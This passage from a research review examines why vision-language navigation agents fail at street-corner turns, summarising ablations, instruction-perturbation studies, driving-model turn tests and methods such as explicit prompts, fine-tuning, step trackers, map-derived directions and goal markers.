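Zhuang and colleagues tested several versions of their agent with GPT-4o on 50 tasks. Most of the changes affected what the model saw or how it used the images.

| Version of the agent | Subtasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard agent | 34.38 |
| One call both describes the view and chooses the action | 33.54 |
| Depth images added | 33.39 |
| No explicit reasoning before acting | 32.21 |
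| No colour-coded image | 31.90 |
| Images cut into vertical strips | 31.22 |

The standard agent chooses its actions from a written description, which could leave out the difference between two street corners. But the agent did no better when a single call handled both the images and the action. Depth images, which show how far away things are, didn't help either. Zhuang and colleagues note that these images can add noise if the model misreads the colours that represent distance.

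These results don't rule out either explanation. The scores differ by at most about 3 percentage points, which is far too little to interpret with 50 tasks, and they cover all kinds of subtask. A version that helped only at turns might hardly change the total, because so many runs end before the first turn.

Exact measurements may be more useful than depth images. The agent in *AgenticNav* (2026) can call a tool that returns distances and can consult a memory. It had less than half as many stop-related failures as SmartWay, an earlier agent that chooses among predicted waypoints. In real-world trials, memory-related failures fell by nearly half. These results suggest that some failures come from poor information about distance and history, but the two agents also move in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each tool.

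Zhou and colleagues came closer to changing only the record of the robot's position. They gave models with primitive actions optional map tools that also estimated the robot's position and showed its path so far. With the tools, success rose from 70.7% to 76% for Claude Opus 5 and fell from 83% to 79% for Claude Fable 5.1, though each had only one run with them. For Opus 5.5, with three runs, success barely changed, from 82.3% to 82.7%. If these models often failed because they had lost track of where they had been, the tools would probably have produced a larger and more consistent gain, provided that the models used them.

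### Hiding, reversing and adding words

Two studies from 2023 tested how much navigation models use the words in their instructions. Both studies used smaller models trained for indoor routes, so the results do not describe current VLMs.

Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023), in *Which way is 'right'?*, hid certain kinds of words from three trained models. In another condition, they swapped "left" and "right" throughout the instructions. Two of the models, VLN-BERT and AirBert, rank up to 30 whole routes and choose the one that best matches the instruction. The third, Recurrent-VLN-BERT, chooses one move at a time. The table shows how often each model reached the original goal in unfamiliar buildings.

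| Change to the instruction | VLN-BERT (%) | AirBert (%) | Recurrent-VLN-BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.90 | 66.45 | 62.75 |
| Nouns hidden | 43.68 | 49.94 | 43.93 |
| "Left" and "right" hidden | 55.56 | 65.82 | 54.66 |
| "Left" and "right" swapped | 56.07 | 66.03 | 46.70 |

Swapping left and right made almost no difference to the route-ranking models. Hahn and colleagues suggest that these models match nouns to objects along each candidate route. If only one route passes a piano and a green sofa, a model can identify it without using the turn directions. When given no instruction, VLN-BERT still chose the correct route in 30% of runs.

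The step-by-step model did use the directions, since wrong directions lowered its performance more than missing ones. Even so, it reached the original goal in nearly half the runs with left and right swapped. Some instructions may have contained neither word, and in others the landmarks may have been enough to guide it there.

It can be hard to tell from success rates which word affected which move, because one early mistake can make a whole route fail. Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023), in *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, therefore looked at a single decision. They led a model called HAMT along the first part of a route, cut the instruction off there, and recorded the probability of each possible next move. Then they repeated the test with a sentence added to the instruction, such as "Turn right and walk forward."

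The sentence raised the probability of moving to a point on the right by 0.44, and the matching sentence for left raised the probability of moving left by 0.38. The probability of stopping fell from about 65% to 19% on average across the directions tested. Since the position, images and earlier moves were the same with and without the sentence, the added words must have caused the change.

These sentences state the step that "turn right" leaves out. Yang and colleagues included the walking step because their agent could not rotate on the spot and could only move to a neighbouring point or stop. In early trials with the direction alone, the effect was weaker. This is weak evidence that explicit wording helps, because they give no figures for those trials and the agent could not have made the mistake of rotating and stopping.

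An instruction that ends without telling the agent to stop still implies that it should. Adding an explicit sentence such as "This is your destination" raised HAMT's probability of stopping from 0.65 to 0.72, and a similar addition raised another model's from 0.47 to 0.66. The benefit of explicit wording can therefore differ a lot between models.

### Two valid instructions at the same fork

Reversing a direction may produce an instruction that no route fits, so the model has no correct response to it. Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *NAVBIND*, avoided this problem by giving models two instructions that both described real routes from the same place. They built the tests as follows:

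1. They found two routes in the same building that share a stretch leading up to a fork and then separate.
2. They cut the written directions for each route at the fork, into a completed part and a remaining part.
3. They replayed one of the routes as far as the fork, which fixed the model's position, images and past actions.
4. They gave the model the completed part followed by the remaining part of either route.
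5. They compared its response with the correct next actions for each branch, up to a maximum of four.

For example, the robot might be able to turn left or continue up some stairs, and only the end of the instruction specifies which. The full set has 3,252 such situations. The four models tested are vision-language-action models trained for navigation, and all choose from forward, left, right and stop.

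Sun and colleagues check which actions a model generates, but also how likely it considers the correct ones. Its preferences may shift even if its top choice stays the same. For models that produce several actions at once, they calculate:

L(s, g) = −(1/N) Σ log p( z(k) | P + S(s), H, z(1) … z(k−1) )

Here g is the branch whose correct actions are scored, and s is the branch the instruction describes. P is the completed part of the instruction, S(s) is the remaining part, and H is the history. The correct actions are tokens z(1) to z(N). For each token, the model receives the correct earlier tokens, so an early mistake does not affect the rest. A low L means the model assigns the actions a high probability. For models that produce one action at a time, the robot carries out each correct action before the next one is scored.

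The effect of the instruction is then:

d(A) = L(B, A) − L(A, A)

d(B) = L(A, B) − L(B, B)

Each value is positive if the matching instruction makes that branch's actions more likely. The average can be positive even when one value is negative. Suppose each correct action for branch A has a probability of 0.6 under instruction A and 0.3 under instruction B. Then d(A) is log(0.6/0.3), or 0.69. If each correct action for branch B has a probability of 0.2 under instruction B and 0.3 under instruction A, d(B) is log(0.2/0.3), or −0.41. The average is 0.14, even though instruction B makes the correct actions for branch B less likely than instruction A does. Sun and colleagues therefore also report how often both values are positive.

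The table shows their results. Success is the share of routes the models completed in unfamiliar buildings on a separate benchmark, as their developers reported it. The third column converts the average of d into a ratio.

| Model | Success (%) | Times likelier the correct actions are under the matching instruction | Both branches become likelier (%) | Same actions under both instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
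| Uni-NaVid | 56.1 | 1.01 | 29.15 | 85.79 |
| FutureNav | 54.5 | 1.55 | 70.60 | 25.49 |
| StreamVLN | 54.4 | 2.31 | 80.38 | 32.41 |
| JanusVLN | 51.4 | 1.44 | 72.88 | 30.75 |

Uni-NaVid had the highest success rate, but its behavior barely depended on which branch the instruction described. In 29.15% of situations, each branch became more likely when the instruction described it, only slightly above the 25% expected if the two probabilities rose or fell at random and independently. Even 25% may be too low a baseline, because probability taken from one branch often goes to the other. A model that reacted at random could therefore get both branches right, or both wrong, more than 25% of the time.

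StreamVLN and FutureNav have nearly equal success rates, but both branches became more likely in about 80% of situations for StreamVLN and 71% for FutureNav. A navigation score alone would not show this difference, but four models are too few to establish how success and the influence of language are related in general.

A change in a model's actions is also weak evidence that it followed a change in the instruction. FutureNav changed its actions more often than StreamVLN did, but responded correctly less often. Sun and colleagues also tested the models by changing only the route the robot had taken to the fork and the words describing that route, while keeping the remaining instruction and the correct actions the same. JanusVLN (75% versus 69% of cases) and FutureNav (72% versus 75%) chose different actions about as often after this irrelevant change as they did when the instruction described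 another branch. StreamVLN did so less often after the irrelevant change (49% versus 68%).

StreamVLN also responded less to the remaining instruction when the completed part was longer. Average d was 0.89 when the completed part had at most 47 tokens and 0.77 when it had at least 77. The drop is modest but fits the idea that text about finished steps can interfere with the current step.

StreamVLN was also less sensitive to the instruction's wording when choosing between going forward and turning than when choosing between left and right. When one branch required a left turn and the other a right turn, it produced the same actions under both instructions in 27% of cases. When the choice was between going forward and turning, this rose to 37% for left turns and 33% for right turns. A robot at a street corner has a similar choice between walking and rotating, but turning across a street requires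 both, whereas at a fork they belong to different routes.

These tests cover only the next few actions and do not count false completion claims. They also require the model's action probabilities, which the developers of many commercial models do not publish. For those models, an experimenter would have to repeat each situation many times and count how often the model takes each action.

### Cars that plan the turn but don't complete it

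An agent can also fail a turn when there is hardly any wording to misread. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models on 269 turns in simulators reconstructed from real drives. The models receive a command such as "left", "right" or "straight", or a route to follow.

Four of the six released models planned 86% to 95% of turns correctly on a benchmark that scores a four-second plan from a recorded drive, which suggested that they could plan a turn. When the six models had to do the driving, they passed only 36% of turns on average.

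Gao, Gao and colleagues investigated where the turns went wrong by starting the same model on the same turn from eight slightly different positions, headings or speeds. The model often passed from some starts and failed from others. Before the junction, the failing car's heading was worse than the passing car's in about half of the comparisons, roughly what chance would produce, but five metres into the junction it was worse in 82%.

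They then changed the heading directly. Rotating the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction made it fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it had previously passed, but only in one direction, which differed between models. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs.

Gao, Gao and colleagues made the opposite change to failed turns. They corrected each of the model's plans by the car's current heading error, measured against a human driver's path. The typical correction was less than 2 degrees. This rescued 36 of 71 failed turns across three sets of tests (7 of 10, 9 of 19 and 20 of 42). Corrections of the same size in a random direction rescued only 3 of the 71, which shows that the direction of the correction mattered and that the rescues were not just the effect of a small disturbance.

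In another test, more accurate navigation points fixed 6 of 12 failed turns for one model, but just delivering the points 0.2 seconds later fixed 4 of the 12. Without that control, the first result could be mistaken for good evidence that poor navigation input had caused the failures. Giving the turn command earlier fixed at most 2 of about 20 failed turns in the two models tested.

One model, WA-JEPA, barely used the command. Changing the command from left to right at a T-junction moved the end of its planned path by less than one degree, compared with about 80 degrees for two other models. WA-JEPA usually followed the visible road, yet it passed 68% of the turns on one benchmark, more than any other model. A model can therefore do well on turns without using the command, as long as the surroundings make the route clear.

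Another, DrivoR, used the command mainly at low speed. Gao, Gao and colleagues gave it a false speed reading of 2 metres per second on 110 turns that it had missed, and it then made 63 of them. The speed input therefore affected whether the model acted on a command it already had. Similarly, a VLM could fail to act on an instruction that its running summary contradicts.

Written reasoning may not reveal the cause either, and an experimenter who read only that text could easily misjudge what the model was responding to. Alpamayo 1.5 writes a sentence before each plan, but within 25 metres of a turn, that sentence mentioned turning in only 9.5% to 17% of cases. When it named the wrong side, the plan still mostly followed the navigation input.

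Small heading errors account for only some of the failures. About half of the tested turns still failed after the corrections. In one of the simulators, WA-JEPA and DrivoR most often did not take the turn, while Alpamayo 1.5 most often stalled. The robot in SimWorld-MMNav rotates by exactly 90 degrees, so a heading error of a few degrees cannot explain why it stops at the near corner. It is still useful to borrow the method of correcting one suspected cause and comparing the result with that of an equally large but uninformative change.

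### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied both the wording of a turn instruction and the quality of perception. A direct test would start a robot at the near corner, facing north, and use four conditions.

| | Ordinary perception | Perfect perception |
|---|---|---|
| Terse wording | "Turn right at the intersection", with camera images | The same words, with correct text descriptions of the current and expected views |
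| Explicit wording | "Cross the street to the far corner, then turn right", with camera images | The same words, with correct text descriptions |

The main measure would be the share of runs in which the model rotates first, then reports completion without taking a step. Every run should begin with the same accurate history and offer the same actions. The program should write each later summary so the model's own notes cannot cause the error.

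The test needs a control for length, because explicit wording is longer and a longer instruction might change the model's behaviour whatever it contains. A third version could add an irrelevant remark, perhaps about the weather, to the terse wording. The test should also include corners where one rotation is enough. Otherwise, a model that crossed every street would seem to interpret every turn correctly.

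The next table shows how to interpret different results. The percentages are invented, and each is the share of runs in which the agent makes a claim right after the first rotation.

| Terse, ordinary | Explicit, ordinary | Terse, perfect | Explicit, perfect | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% | Literal reading |
| 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% | Faulty perception |
| 60% | 10% | 10% | 5% | Literal reading and faulty perception together |
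| 60% | 50% | 50% | 10% | Literal reading or faulty perception, each enough alone |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Something else |

In the first row, the model stops early even with correct descriptions of both views, and only rewording the instruction helps, which would be good evidence for a literal reading. In the second row, the model stops early even when it is instructed to cross, probably because it treats the crossing as already done.

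In the third row, the early claim occurs only when both causes are present, so correcting either one is enough. In the fourth row, fixing one problem leaves the other in place. The model may still mistake the near corner for the far one when the wording is explicit, or think that one rotation completes the turn when it has perfect descriptions.

The last row would require further tests. If the model still rotated right when told to turn left, the words would have little influence on the action. If it rotated left and then said it had finished, it would be using at least the direction, and the experimenter could test whether it says this after any first action. The experimenter could also compare runs in which the model writes its own summary with runs in which the program writes an accurate one, to see whether the history adds to the problem.

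The model may also stop making early claims but still get the turn wrong. It might walk past the far corner, or cross without rotating. The experimenter should therefore also record the final position and heading, and every action before the claim.

With about 40 runs per condition, the test would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 30%. Detecting a 30-point difference in how much explicit wording helps under ordinary and perfect perception would take about twice as many runs per condition. The runs should use many corners, because results from 40 attempts at the same one might depend more on that corner than on the model.

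## What makes a model carry out the unstated steps?

The instruction "turn right at the intersection" doesn't mention crossing the street, even when the route requires it. A better prompt or more training can help the model infer the crossing. Designers can also use a map to add the missing step before the instruction reaches the model that moves the robot, or show the robot where it should end up so that it relies less on the wording.

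### Asking the model to reason first

Many developers ask a model to reason in writing before it acts, which gives it a chance to notice a missing step. When Zhuang and colleagues removed explicit reasoning from their GPT-4o agent, subtask success fell from 34.38% to 32.21%. They name explicit reasoning as one of the agent's two most useful parts.

The test covered only 50 tasks. In a task with four subtasks, each completed subtask adds half a percentage point to the average, so the difference amounts to about four subtasks. If the difference between the versions typically varied by 25 points from one task to the next, the average difference would have a margin of error of about 7 points.

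It is also unclear whether the 50 tasks were easy or hard. The standard agent's score of 34.38% is identical to GPT-4o's published score on the hard tasks. GPT-4o scored 33.07% on the easy tasks, and the 1.3-point difference between its two scores is more than half the apparent effect of reasoning. The result is compatible with reasoning helping, making no difference or doing slight harm.

Asking a model to reason also leaves it to infer the unstated steps on its own. A model that interprets "turn right" as a single rotation can write a careful paragraph about which direction is right and still omit the other steps the instruction implies.

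### Writing the crossing into the prompt

A prompt can instead state what a turn involves. The SimWorld-MMNav prompt includes a warning that one rotation may not be enough, but doesn't mention crossing the street. *WayTrace* (Patel, Frey and colleagues, 2026) uses a much more specific prompt in its system for following a web map's walking directions with a robot that has wheels on its legs. A VLM called the orchestrator reads the directions and picks one short command at a time, and a second model carries it out. The orchestrator's prompt splits every street crossing into a fixed series of commands.

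| When the command is due | Command |
|---|---|
| Close to the crosswalk | "Go straight onto the crosswalk to the far end kerb" (or left, or right) |
| On the crosswalk, facing the far kerb | "Cross the road" |
| About 5 metres from the far kerb | "Continue rightwards on the sidewalk" (or leftwards, or straight on) |

The last command already includes the turn after the crossing, and the prompt rules out a separate command to turn at the intersection. For the robot at the near corner, "turn right at the intersection" would therefore become these three commands, in this order. The middle command is included because a command to go left or right onto the crosswalk would keep turning the robot after it stepped onto the road.

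With this prompt, the model no longer has to work out that a turn can include a crossing, because the prompt's writer has already done so. MARCO's programmers did something similar for corridors. The model still has to judge when each command is due, and sometimes gets this wrong. Patel and colleagues replayed 957 decisions from earlier runs and counted the errors that would have ended the mission. The orchestrator made 20 in 244 decisions about entering a crosswalk, 9 in 87 about leaving one, and none in 200 where it only had to keep the current command. With the same prompt, GPT-6 Sol made 6 errors at entries and 7 at exits.

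Patel and colleagues did not test a shorter prompt, so it is unclear how much the list of commands helps. A written rule also covers only the situations its author thought of. This one handles crosswalks in detail but would not help with a different unstated step, such as opening a gate.

### Training on correct routes

Training can teach a model what turns usually involve. Zhuang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the weakest models in their zero-shot tests, on 20,000 steps from 200 routes through 100 generated cities. A path planner with the full map produced the routes, so every step in the training data was correct. About a third of the building types appeared only in the test cities.

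At each step, the model received the current image, the expected view, the instruction, the heading and the list of past actions. It learned to reply with four things:

1. The heading the robot should have at the end of the subtask
2. The remaining distance
3. The remaining actions, written out as a plan
4. The next action

For the robot at the near corner, the correct reply would list east, 20 metres, four steps forward and then a right turn, and finally "forward" as the next action. The model has to write down the missing steps before it chooses a movement, so this training teaches the inference directly. Zhuang and colleagues did not train a version that predicts only the next action, a comparison that would have shown how much the extra targets contribute.

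The table shows the scores before and after training on the easy tasks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Score | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full tasks completed | 0 (0 to 4.1) | 4.0 (1.1 to 13.2) |
| Subtasks completed | 16.86 (10.5 to 26.0) | 52.45 (39.5 to 66.0) |
| Distance progress | 7.82 (5.4 to 10.3) | 53.63 (42.8 to 64.5) |

The gains in subtasks and distance are far too large to be due to chance. The 4% for full tasks is about two successes in 50 runs. Without training on the task, o3 and o3-pro completed slightly more full tasks (5.0% and 8.3%) but fewer subtasks.

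These scores don't show whether the model learned to turn. If every task has four subtasks, with the turn third, at most about a third of runs reached the turn before training and at least half reached it afterwards. But the share of runs that completed the turn after training could be anywhere from 6% to 69%. At 6%, nearly every run would have reached the turn and failed there, while at 69%, every run that reached the turn would have completed it, and almost all of those runs would then have failed to reach the destination.

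Zhuang and colleagues provide more direct evidence with an example in which the trained model reasoned that it had to cross the street to match the expected view, and then completed the task. They describe this as the first time a model had reasoned about such intermediate steps. The example shows that training can produce the missing inference, but they do not report how often it did.

The model may also have learned that the route in this benchmark always continues to another waypoint after a turn, without learning to infer what a speaker means. That would be enough to follow most walking directions, but not to follow an operator who only wants the agent to turn in place.

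### Why correct routes don't teach recovery

Even a model that chose the right action 98% of the time would get through 100 steps without a mistake in only 13% of runs. After the first mistake, the robot may be somewhere that no training route passes through, where the model is more likely to make another mistake.

A robot that mistakenly rotates right at the near corner, for example, must rotate back to the left before crossing. A shortest-path planner never rotates one way and then straight back, so the training routes contain no examples of this. The action histories in the training data are also always correct, so the model gets no practice at noticing an earlier mistake. Zhuang and colleagues found that the trained model struggled to recover from errors, and they consider this part of the reason full success stayed low.

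The model also had trouble when the expected view showed a place far from the robot, because it could not judge its progress when that view overlapped little with the robot's current view. Near the end of a subtask, it could estimate the remaining distance and actions accurately.

Zhuang and colleagues suggest adding corrective demonstrations or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. They tried reinforcement learning on another model that had first learned to imitate correct routes, and it completed 28.37% of subtasks but no full tasks. They attribute this partly to rewards that were too rare for the model to learn which actions had helped. Because the models differed, this result doesn't show how reinforcement learning would have affected the fine-tuned VLM.

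### One model to track the step, another to take it

The usual way to add corrective demonstrations is DAgger, which lets the model make its own mistakes and has an expert label the correct next action wherever the model ends up. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Routes to Steps* that such a label can correct the next movement without correcting the reason for the mistake. The model may have been working on the wrong part of the instruction, or carrying out the right part badly.

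Their system, Route2Step, gives these jobs to two VLMs with 3 billion parameters each:

(s, m) = tracker( I, all views so far )

next actions = mover( I, s, m, recent views )

The tracker receives the whole instruction and a sample of up to 16 images from the run. It outputs the current step, such as "turn left at the stairs", and a state, either "normal" or "recovering". The mover uses the step, the state and up to eight recent images to choose up to three small movements.

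To train the tracker, Huang and colleagues needed to know which part of each demonstrated path belonged to which step. For one of their two datasets, a language model rewrote the instructions as ordered steps, and a program then cut each path into one piece per step. It chose the cuts with the lowest total cost, where the cost of one piece is:

cost = 0.4 · M + 0.6 · A + 0.05 · (L − T/n)²

M measures how poorly the images match the step's words, and A measures how poorly the movements match the direction in the words. L is the number of images in the piece, T is the number in the whole path, and n is the number of steps. An extra rule for stairs uses changes in height.

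This formula favours a fairly literal division, because a forward movement in a piece labelled "turn right" counts as a mismatch. If a path crossed a street and then turned, the program would tend to assign the crossing to the step before the turn, such as "walk to the intersection". The mover could still learn to cross, but as part of that earlier step.

The end of each piece sets the position and heading required for that step. During further training, a step counts as finished only when the robot is within 1.5 metres of that position and 45 degrees of that heading. A robot that only rotated at the near corner would be too far from the required position, so "turn right" would remain the current step. This teaches the tracker that a step ends at a place, even when the instruction gives only a direction.

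Huang and colleagues then let the mover try each step several times. Every attempt provided training labels for the tracker. If all the attempts failed, an expert guided the robot back to the path, and only those recovery movements became new training examples for the mover. The table compares combinations of this extra training on 1,839 indoor routes.

| Extra training after the correct demonstrations | Routes completed (%) |
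|---|---|
| None | 48.1 |
| 11,500 recovery examples for the mover | 49.4 |
| 200,000 DAgger examples for the mover | 49.8 |
| 190,000 step labels for the tracker | 50.6 |
| Step labels and 200,000 DAgger examples | 54.4 |
| Step labels and 11,500 recovery examples | 55.3 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the two best combinations are too close to rank. But both did clearly better than training only the mover, which suggests that many failures came from losing track of the current step. The step labels helped mainly when the robot had left the route. In one test of such cases, they raised the tracker's accuracy from 44% to 54%, while its accuracy on the correct path stayed at about 59%.

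Better tracking alone did not lead to more completed routes. Huang and colleagues trained a single 7-billion-parameter model on the same material. It identified the current step slightly more often than the tracker did, but it completed only 50.7% of routes, compared with 55.3% for the pair. This may be because the single model did not write down the current step before acting, but it also received a different selection of images.

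Telling other models the current step also helped. With no further training, success rose from 42.5% to 47.4% for NaVid and from 52.1% to 54.6% for Uni-NaVid, which barely responded to changes in the instruction in Sun and colleagues' tests. Two stronger models gained about one percentage point or less. On a 120-word route in a real laboratory, StreamVLN completed an average of 2.2 of the seven steps without the tracker and 4.0 with it, but it never finished the route in five attempts, while Route2Step finished in three of five.

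Route2Step uses a separate model to track progress. It does not add the unstated steps to the instructions, and the model that controls movement still has to learn from demonstrations what "turn right" involves. SimWorld-MMNav already gives its agents one instruction at a time, so identifying the current step would help less there. A tracker might still keep a model from treating a turn as finished just because "turned right" appears in its own summary.

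### Taking the crossing from a map

WayTrace adds the missing steps from a map before any model reads the directions. It requests a walking route from Google, replans it along the footpaths and crossings in OpenStreetMap, and turns the result into directions such as "Turn left onto the crosswalk and cross the road."

Every two seconds, the orchestrator receives the nearby directions, a satellite image with the route drawn on it, and camera images from the last 15 metres. It then keeps or replaces the current command. The second model, which Patel and colleagues trained on 1.19 million examples, draws the path for that command as ten points in the camera image. A third program steers the robot along the path and around obstacles.

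In a simulation of Zurich's old town, Patel and colleagues ran ten missions of 152 to 864 metres, three times each. A run succeeded only if the robot reached its destination and used the crosswalk at every crossing. WayTrace succeeded in 83.3% of runs, and in 63.3% with a drifting position error that averaged 7 metres. The same error lowered the success rates of two systems that used the same steering program but followed map coordinates instead of words, from 63.3% to 10.0% and from 36.7% to 23.3%. Even with perfect positioning, these two systems crossed outside the crosswalk at 32% and 55% of crossings, compared with 2% for WayTrace.

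To measure how much the orchestrator's mistakes reduced success, Patel and colleagues replaced it with a program that had access to the robot's true position and gave each command at the right point on the route. The robot then completed 27 of 30 runs (90.0%), up from 25. Three other language-following models received commands from a similar program, with wording and timing adjusted for each model. None completed more than two of its 30 runs, and all their successes came on the shortest mission. In a separate test on single images, these models chose the wrong side in about a quarter to a third of turns. Spelling out the steps therefore helps little if the model that moves the robot can't carry them out reliably.

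WayTrace's path-drawing model also needs information about what the robot has already done. Patel and colleagues compared it with a version that received only the current image, using commands such as "Turn left at the intersection and continue along the street." That version completed 56% of turns, and the robot turned again after finishing in 56% of turn runs. With earlier images, the model completed 95% of turns, and the robot turned again in 9% of turn runs. Turning again is the opposite error to stopping after one rotation, but in both cases the system has misjudged whether the turn is complete.

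The full system sometimes made the same mistake on real streets. It completed three missions in central Zurich without help. On a fourth, 1.37 kilometres long, the operator had to step in twice because the orchestrator kept issuing a turn command after the robot had turned. The operator replaced the command with "continue straight along the path", and the robot carried on. On another mission, the orchestrator gave a crossing command several metres too early, so the robot stepped onto the road beside the crosswalk. A new command takes about three seconds to affect the robot's path, which is too slow for the robot to stop safely for a red light or an approaching tram.

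WayTrace moves most of the inference to the map and the person who writes the prompt. Any crossing missing from the map will also be missing from the directions. Patel and colleagues also tried the system once without a map, on a 127-metre simulated route with six directions written the way a person might give them, such as turning into a lane just before a particular shop. The robot reached its destination, but one short run is not enough to tell how well the models fill in missing steps themselves.

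### Drawing the destination into the robot's view

A robot that can see where it has to go depends less on the wording of its instructions. In *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built StereoNav, a navigation model that is shown its goal as a red dot in the camera images. A program calculates the goal's position relative to the camera and draws the dot there. If the goal is outside the camera's view, the dot usually appears at the left or right edge of the image, depending on which way the robot would have to turn.

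One reason for this approach was that unclear instructions were more common among failed runs. Three VLMs judged whether the instructions for 100 failed and 100 successful runs of StreamVLN allowed more than one path. On average, they judged that the instructions did so in 48% of the failed runs and 23% of the successful ones. This is only a correlation, and people did not check the models' judgements.

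Testing the dot itself gives better evidence. In a simple one-camera version of the model, adding the dot raised success on indoor routes from 34.4% to 52.3%. The full version, which uses two cameras and also learns to estimate depth, reached 72.8%, and 81.1% with more training data. The best earlier model with a single forward view had reached 64.7%, but it was not given the goal's location, so the comparison is unequal. Wang, Fang and colleagues did not test the full version without the dot.

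They also moved the dot away from the true goal to see how much the model relied on it. The last column of the table shows how often the robot came within 3 metres of the true goal at any point in the run.

| Average error in the dot's location (m) | Routes completed (%) | Came near the goal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.8 | 76.6 |
| 0.7 | 70.3 | 74.7 |
| 1.4 | 65.4 | 72.4 |
| 2.0 | 50.6 | 71.5 |

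With an error of 2 metres, the robot still came near the goal almost as often but stopped in the right place much less often. The model seems to depend on the dot to decide where to stop, and a robot that claims completion at the near corner gets that decision wrong.

A dot on the far corner could make the street crossing obvious. Before the turn, the dot would be straight ahead of the robot, 20 metres away. If the robot rotated right too soon, the dot would move to the left edge of the image. The robot would still need the word "right" to face the correct way when it arrived.

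However, StereoNav marks only the final destination. In the earlier worked example, the goal is 300 metres east and 20 metres north of the near corner. A robot that had just turned right at that corner would see the dot less than 4 degrees to the left of straight ahead, even if there were buildings in the way. It could walk down the wrong sidewalk for most of the route before the dot moved noticeably to one side. The dot would help with the crossing only if someone marked the end of each subtask, as SimWorld-MMNav already does with its expected views. A dot would be easier to use than a picture, because the model would not have to distinguish two similar views of the same street. Waypoint actions also let a model choose a place, but they don't show which place is correct.

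This approach removes much of the need to infer the missing steps, but only if someone can supply the goal's location. In simulation, it came from the dataset. In real-world trials, the speaker provided it, for example by adding that the goal was "about 7 meters ahead and 1 meter to the left", and a GPT model extracted it from the command. StereoNav succeeded in 60.6% of these trials, compared with 24.3% for the best trained model that did not use a dot. Wang, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that StereoNav cannot yet work without information about the goal's location.
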